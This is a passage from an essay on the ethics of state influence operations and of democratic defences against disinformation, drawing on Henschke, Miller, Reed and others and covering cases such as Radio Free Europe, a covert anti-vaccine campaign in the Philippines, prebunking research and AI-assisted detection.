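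From 1950, Radio Free Europe broadcast from West Germany to the countries under Soviet control. It officially belonged to the National Committee for a Free Europe, a private group of American citizens. But *Uncertainty and caution*, a history of early American psychological warfare, explains that the CIA had organised the committee and was secretly funding it. A public campaign called the Crusade for Freedom asked ordinary Americans to donate.

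The station generally made its listeners better informed, because it gave them news that their own censored media wouldn't carry. They didn't know the CIA funded it, but they knew it was a Western station hostile to communism and could discount what it said. The secret funding arguably wronged Americans more than it wronged the listeners. The Crusade led donors to think they were supporting a private venture, and voters couldn't judge what their government was doing.

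The broadcasts failed badly once, during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, when some of them encouraged rebels to expect Western help that never came. People were deciding whether to risk their lives, and this false expectation made their decisions worse, whether or not the broadcasters believed help was coming. The CIA stopped funding the station in the early 1970s, after its role had become public. Congress then funded the station openly and it carried on, which suggests that it could have done most of its good work without the secrecy.

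**The campaign against Chinese vaccines.** In June 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had secretly run a campaign in the Philippines from 2020 to 2021 to discredit Chinese medical aid, including the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on Twitter (now X) that posed as Filipinos, many of which used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". A senior officer involved told Reuters that those running the campaign had wanted to drag China through the mud and had not looked at it from a public health perspective.

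This campaign fails both tests. It used Filipinos' fear for their health to damage a third country's reputation, and the false identities hid this from them. It also misinformed people who had to make an important medical decision. The Philippines is an American ally that holds elections, so nobody can defend the campaign as help for people under an autocracy. The Pentagon pointed out that China had falsely blamed the United States for the pandemic, but Filipinos were not responsible for that.

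Nobody knows how many people, if any, refused a vaccine because of the campaign. The number affects how much harm the campaign did, but not whether its makers treated people as tools. American officials also had an honest alternative, which was to say under their own names that Sinovac's vaccine had done worse in trials than some Western ones.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain published intelligence about Russia's troop movements and plans. They wanted to influence people, but they did it openly, and the information helped Ukrainians and others prepare. Of the three cases, this one fits Henschke's exception best.

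The disclosures still required trust, because the governments chose what to release and kept most of their evidence secret. The same essay cites Iraq as a warning of what happens when governments claim more than they know. Whether the governments' warnings were honest depends on whether officials described the evidence and its gaps as they saw them at the time, not on whether the invasion happened. The invasion proved the warnings right, but if Vladimir Putin had changed his mind, perhaps because of the disclosures, they would have looked false and been just as honest.

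A 2026 article in Small Wars Journal draws a similar lesson from the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. It argues that by publishing its intelligence, Britain chose the terms and timing of the dispute and gave its allies "no choice but to act". Presenting evidence that leaves allies without a good excuse for inaction is different from manipulating them, even if it sounds like a threat to their autonomy.

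### The case for responding in kind

Łukasz Kamieński, a political scientist at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, argues in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Beyond defense* (2024) that restraint is a luxury and that the West should go on the offensive. He says free speech, a free press and open markets give hostile states access to democratic societies, while those states censor their own networks and imprison critics. He points out that in 2016 a brigadier general could approve a strike on Islamic State fighters, but an information operation against them needed a major general's approval, and one on social media needed approval from the highest level of the Pentagon.

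It seems absurd to require more permission for lying to a fighter than for killing him. Henschke can agree, because his definition concerns civilians. Some extra caution still makes sense online, where a lie meant for fighters can easily reach everyone else.

Kamieński's main proposal is a "reverse CogWar" aimed at the populations of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which would "communicate the truth". Henschke's exception might well cover that. Telling Russians how many of their soldiers have died, for example, would increase their capacity to decide whether to support the war. However, Kamieński also wants to "re-indoctrinate" these populations, which would only change who decides what they think, and he ends by quoting Churchill's remark that in wartime truth needs a bodyguard of lies.

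The size of the disadvantage is uncertain as well. If Russia's 2016 posts had as little effect on voters as Eady and colleagues found, then a democracy that declines to run similar operations isn't giving up very much. And the censorship that Kamieński describes would also block many of the West's lies, so copying Russia's methods wouldn't make the contest equal. (It would block much of the truth too, which is a problem for his better proposal.)

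Serning's position differs from Kamieński's, though the two are sometimes easy to confuse. In his Small Wars Journal essay, he uses "dark pragmatism" to describe Russia's approach, which counts a claim as true if it serves Russian greatness and gives almost no weight to the people it harms. He wants the West to adopt a humanist version that respects dignity, autonomy and freedom of information. He criticizes existing ethical frameworks, including Henschke's, for a naive faith that people will change their minds when shown the facts.

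Henschke's two tests don't require that faith. A true story can be moving, and telling it well doesn't treat the audience as tools. Serning offers some help with a question Sharma raises in her review, how to tell a counter-narrative from manipulation. He suggests that emotional messaging may be acceptable if it comes with accurate information, helps people act on values they already hold, doesn't exploit vulnerable states of mind, and could be defended in public if it came to light. The Philippine campaign would fail the last condition, because in 2024 the Pentagon could defend it only by talking about China.

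Serning and Henschke do disagree about true information that hurts one's own side. Serning holds that an opinion poll from Ukraine or Taiwan can be valid from a Western perspective and harmful from an enemy's, or the reverse, and he judges it by its effect on Western goals. If an accurate poll showed that Ukrainians were tired of fighting, they would, on Henschke's view, have every right to know this about each other, however inconvenient it was for NATO. Serning's commitment to freedom of information should lead him to agree, but then he can't judge polls by their effect on Western goals.

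### Where Miller draws the line

Miller gives the most careful case for retaliating with disinformation. He argues from reciprocity that if members of a hostile state attack a democracy with disinformation, the democracy may in principle use it against them. He sees two difficulties. Lies can lead to violence, and many of them work only if they reach the whole population, including people who have done nothing wrong. An ordinary Russian who supports the troll farms may himself be a victim of Russian propaganda, and nobody can reliably distinguish him from someone who knows what is going on.

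Miller therefore thinks three measures are probably enough in peacetime. A democracy can defend itself at home, send truthful counter-narratives to the hostile state's population, and aim deceptive or manipulative messages at the people responsible, such as members of that state's security agencies. Kamieński, too, would start with culpable officials.

The second measure seems to conflict with Miller's claim that foreigners have no moral right to address another country's citizens through mass media on political matters. The best way to reconcile the two is probably through his view that a people may jointly choose whether to listen, and that its elected representatives can make this choice for it. Americans can refuse Russian broadcasts in this way. Hungarians in 1950 had no freely elected representatives, so their government's jamming of Radio Free Europe didn't express any such choice.

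In a just war fought with physical force, Miller would also permit a democracy to deliberately deceive innocent civilians, for example by destroying their well-founded confidence that their army can win. The lie would have to be effective, the least harmful way to achieve its end, and proportionate in its harm to what it achieved. Soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians even under these conditions, but Miller thinks a false belief is a different kind of harm from death or serious injury. The Philippine campaign would still be impermissible by this standard, because the United States was not at war with China, the audience was innocent, and doubts about vaccines in a pandemic can kill.

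Miller classes most covert operations as "dirty hands", acts that wrong someone for the sake of a greater good. Such acts may or may not be justified overall, but he thinks even a good justification doesn't remove the wrong.

Henschke can agree with nearly all of Miller's peacetime limits. He could perhaps also accept lies to the officers who run an attack, since they can hardly object to a rule that lets their victims mislead them. Wartime lies to civilians are harder for him. Such a lie uses civilians as tools and leaves them less informed, so his exception doesn't cover it, yet it might shorten a war and save thousands of lives, including theirs. A flat prohibition seems too strict in that case. But if Henschke allows the lie, he can use dignity and autonomy only to describe the harm it does, and he needs something like necessity and proportionality to decide whether that harm is justified.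 Miller's condition that the lie be effective is also hard to meet, because a government would need good evidence beforehand that the lie would work, and such evidence is scarce.

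## How democracies may defend themselves at home

A government that deletes a hostile campaign's posts also decides what its own citizens may read, and one that answers with official messages is trying to change what they believe. Either response can damage the free communication it is supposed to defend. Clumsy responses also help the attacker, because a wrongly deleted post looks like proof that officials have something to hide.

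Henschke worked on this problem with Alastair Reed of Swansea University before he wrote the book. In *Toward an Ethical Framework for Countering Extremist Propaganda Online*, Henschke and Reed (2021) distinguish five responses to terrorist and other extremist material and ask what could justify each.

### Five responses to extremist propaganda

Disruption makes the material harder to get. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has a unit that looks for terrorist content and reports it to the companies that host it, which decide whether to remove it. A milder version leaves the content up but hides it. YouTube, for instance, stopped recommending some offensive videos that didn't break its rules, and put them behind a warning.

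Henschke and Reed give three possible grounds for disruption, each from a different moral theory. A beheading video shows contempt for the victim and the victim's family, which violates the respect that human rights theories say we owe everyone. A bomb manual may get people killed, which is what matters to a consequentialist. And someone who posts such things again and again shows a settled character, which is what virtue ethics judges. Any of these can be enough if the offence, harm or pattern is significant, but extremism by itself is not. (They concede that "significant" does a lot of the work here and that they haven't defined it.)

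The other four responses leave the material alone and try to influence the audience:

- Redirection uses advertising. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, showed people who searched for certain extremist terms adverts for videos debunking Islamic State's recruiting themes.
- Counter-messaging covers government information, positive stories about social inclusion, and direct rebuttals of extremist claims.
- In one-to-one engagement, former extremists, religious scholars and others talk privately with people who hold extremist views, often after joining their forums under a pseudonym.
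- Education teaches people, especially children, to question sources and to notice when someone is grooming them.

These responses restrict nobody's speech, but a state that sets out to change its citizens' convictions may be manipulating them. Henschke and Reed think the state's duty to protect people can justify some of these efforts, on two conditions. The people who carry them out must be independent of the police, the military and the intelligence services, so social workers, health services or independent charities are better suited. The effort must also become transparent as early as possible, and if it can work only through deception, its designers have to start again.

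Some existing programmes would find the second condition hard to meet. Governments often fund community groups to deliver counter-messages because the audience wouldn't trust an official, and the groups then have to choose whether to disclose the funding. Henschke and Reed point out that disclosure reduces a group's credibility but that later exposure may damage it much more. They are less definite about the counsellor who uses a pseudonym. "As early as possible" might allow a few conversations before the counsellor reveals their identity, but if it allowed the disguise to last until the person had changed his mind, the condition would rule out nothing.

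Henschke and Reed then set five parameters for any response. The first is a presumption in favour of free speech. Second, the decision-maker needs moral authority, which a government gets from its duty to protect citizens and a company gets from users' informed consent to fair terms. Third, the response must be transparent. People whose posts are removed should be able to find out why and appeal, which matters in cases such as Twitter's suspension of a man for threatening to kill a mosquito. Secret measures need outside scrutiny, such as warrants. Fourth, respect for privacy limits attempts to predict who might become an extremist. Fifth, the response has to be likely to work, and its benefits must outweigh the harm it does.

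The last parameter, efficacy, is the hardest to satisfy. In a note, Henschke and Reed acknowledge "an apparent lack of evidence of the actual impact of extremist propaganda". If a government can't show that the propaganda does harm, it can't show that removing it prevents harm. They reply that vague measures of success are common in policy and that governments must still take efficacy seriously. This is rather lenient, since almost any programme could meet such a standard. The problem is smaller for the worst material, because taking down a beheading video spares the victim's family some humiliation even if the video would never have radicalised anyone.

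### A livestreamed attack and a lie about an election

Henschke refined his argument about free speech in *On free public communication and terrorism online* (2021), his chapter in a collection he edited with Seumas Miller and Jonas Feltes. He distinguishes between belief, speech and public communication. He argues that the state should not interfere with what people believe and needs good reasons to punish what they say. But the right to say something does not include a right to have others broadcast it, just as nobody is entitled to airtime from a newsroom.

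He keeps respect and harm as grounds for interfering but replaces the pattern of behaviour with context. Someone who says "we ought to stab those police" can usually be ignored, but not minutes after a knife attack on police in the same street. Anyone who interferes should also be able to say who the communication disrespects, how likely and how serious the harm is, and who would suffer it. They should be able to explain why this situation calls for intervention, whose rights the intervention limits, and what would have to change for the freedom to be restored. Even then, the public interest may favour leaving the material up.

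In a hypothetical case, a gunman broadcasts an attack on a mosque and the government asks a platform to remove every copy. The verdicts here apply the framework and are not Henschke's. The video degrades the dead, could inspire imitators, and is circulating while people are frightened. The government is doing its job by asking, and the platform's terms almost certainly forbid the video. The framework's questions mostly affect how the platform should comply. It should leave up news reports that describe the attack, tell uploaders why it removed their posts, and let them appeal. If it also removes angry comments that it would normally allow, it should stop when the danger has passed. A request for the names of everyone who watched would need a much stronger justification, because watching the video is poor evidence of wanting to imitate the attack.

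The case is different if the same government asks the same platform to remove a false but lawful post claiming that officials in one city threw away thousands of ballots. The post humiliates no victim, and nobody could say how much harm a single post will do. The government's authority is also much weaker, because it may owe its power to the election in question. And citizens have to be free to accuse officials of fraud, since such accusations are sometimes true.

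European law supports the same conclusion. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (Lahmann, Custers and Scott, 2025) explains that a general ban on disinformation merely because it is untrue would violate the European Convention on Human Rights. A state needs a further reason, such as damage to someone's reputation or a threat to national security. So the government should publish its evidence under its own name and leave the post alone. The platform could add a label if its published rules provide for one.

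A post giving the wrong polling date would be different, because people who believed it would lose their vote. Rogers (2025), in *AI, digital literacy and the future of democracy*, recommends banning digital voter suppression and impersonation, and requiring transparency about who pays for advertisements. These rules protect the vote without requiring officials to judge every political claim.

The denial of the 2020 result is Henschke's model example of cognitive warfare, yet almost every post in that campaign would pass his questions if a platform judged each one separately. The damage comes from repetition, so Henschke and Reed's focus on patterns of behaviour fits the campaign better than anything in the later chapter. They cite the 2018 bans on Alex Jones, an American broadcaster, for deliberately spreading misinformation. But a rule that lets a company or a government silence persistent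 liars would also let it silence a candidate during an election. Acting against the persistent use of false identities seems safer. A platform can close a network of accounts run by one person posing as hundreds of others without judging what they say. This would have dealt with the Internet Research Agency, but not with Trump, who posted under his own name.

### Teaching people to recognise disinformation

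Education avoids most of these difficulties, and Henschke favours it. In his University of Twente interview, he says that everyone "from primary school students to politicians" should learn how they are vulnerable to disinformation, how to tell what is factual, and how to respond. This fits his tests of dignity and autonomy well, because a person who has learned to check a source is better able to decide for herself. (It will do less for the politicians who already know that what they are saying is false.)

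The best recent evidence comes from a field experiment with 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages in Bihar, India. For *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a state agency to test a four-month classroom course on health misinformation. According to a summary by the textbook publisher PoliSciData, students who were offered the course became significantly better at telling true health information from false, and the improvement was still there four months later. They also got better at spotting political misinformation, which the course hadn't covered, and their parents improved too.

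Teaching can also make people distrust real news, as the Canadian video about AI disinformation did, and a population that believes nothing is hardly more secure than a gullible one. It therefore matters that the researchers tested true items as well as false ones.

Four months of lessons is expensive, so other researchers have tried "prebunking", which means warning people before they see the misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, describes the usual method as a warning that someone may try to manipulate you, combined with a refutation in advance. The refutation can address one false story or a technique that many false stories share. A government does better to address techniques, because otherwise it would have to tell voters which political stories to disbelieve.

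In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested three short videos of this kind on 19,735 people in 13 surveys. The videos covered scapegoating, taking things out of context, and discrediting opponents. They came from a campaign that reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. The researchers, some of whom work for Google's Jigsaw, found that the videos made viewers better at recognising manipulation.

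But recognising a trick in a survey is easier than noticing it while scrolling. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether training about emotional manipulation helps people spot it unprompted and disengage from it. They found only limited effects. So the cheap method reaches millions of people but may do little for each of them, while the method with better results takes a school term. Neither study tested people against a campaign that adapts to what they have learned.

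### AI as a defence

Since AI can produce disinformation in bulk, some researchers want to use AI to find and stop it. Lahmann and colleagues divide the proposals into systems that detect and monitor campaigns and systems that act against them. One detection system proposed for NATO would analyse text, images and video across many platforms, pick out suspicious patterns of behaviour and trace their origin. Systems that act against campaigns could write factual replies, attach warning labels or reduce a false story's reach. Under the most drastic proposal, the system could, as a last resort, remove messages and ban or punish their authors.

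Even a system that only monitors threatens privacy. To learn how hostile agents differ from ordinary users, it needs data on both, so it has to process information about many people who have done nothing wrong. A system that acts also threatens freedom of expression, the freedom to receive information and the freedom of the media, because the state would be sorting lawful speech into good and bad. Lahmann and colleagues add a people's right to govern itself, which they think includes choosing one's sources, even unreliable ones backed by a foreign power.

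Errors make all of this worse, and even a very good system would make many of them. Suppose 10,000 of ten million posts belong to a hostile campaign, and the system catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 9,500 posts and wrongly flag 99,900, so about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

Henschke and Reed propose that AI flag material and a person make the final decision, through a process that outsiders can examine and users can contest. That would catch the mosquito cases. But Lahmann and colleagues warn that people tend to defer to a machine's output, and that officials who receive an alert will feel pressure to act on it. The reviewer may also be unable to tell from a post whether a foreign state is behind it, since many of the most dangerous false stories start at home and foreign actors only amplify them.

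Lahmann and colleagues object mainly on legal grounds. A state that restricts expression normally has to show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and the threat, and the evidence that these campaigns change behaviour is too weak to show one. The state could appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which allows action against a possible danger before scientists have established how large it is. But this gives officials wide discretion over speech, which a liberal democracy tries to deny them. Lahmann and colleagues therefore insist on a basis in law, so that parliament rather than the executive sets the limits, and on strict proportionality, so that the state interferes no more than necessary.

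They suggest that a future law could permit AI-assisted intervention only once a competent authority had declared a public crisis, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or health. At other times, the platforms' own legal duties would have to be enough. This is stricter than Henschke and Reed's efficacy parameter, and better suited to such weak evidence. However, much would depend on who declares the crisis, because a government about to lose an election has a motive to declare one.

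### Five vulnerabilities and three governments

Elections have weaknesses that no policy on speech can fix. In their 2020 paper, Henschke and colleagues used the 2018 American midterms to identify five, which they call the "Five Is": democratic institutions, election infrastructure, private industry, individuals, and the ideas behind democratic norms. Attackers target individuals and ideas mostly by changing what people believe. Infrastructure is mostly a problem of computer security, while institutions and industry involve both. They stress that the five overlap and affect one another. For example, an intruder who breaks into a voter register makes it easier to claim that the vote was rigged, even if the intruder changes nothing.

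The United States has been weakening its protection of infrastructure. According to Ryan's (2026) brief from the Toda Peace Institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Congress created in 2018, ran a centre that shared warnings with election offices in all fifty states. Ryan lists the dismantling of federal election security as one of four threats to the 2026 midterms.

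The European Union has focused on regulating industry. Its Digital Services Act treats political disinformation as a systemic threat and requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risk. This leaves most decisions about particular posts to companies, whose authority comes from their contracts with users. However, the EU itself banned the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022.

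Australia set up an Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce in 2018 to operate during federal elections. *Australia's Democratic Coordination in an Age of Foreign Interference*, a 2026 commentary from the British think tank RUSI, reports that the taskforce is now permanent and supports elections at every level. It brings together police, intelligence, financial and diplomatic agencies, which advise an independent electoral commissioner. This fits Henschke and Reed's rule about security agencies as long as the intelligence officers only inform the commissioner and leave persuading voters to others.
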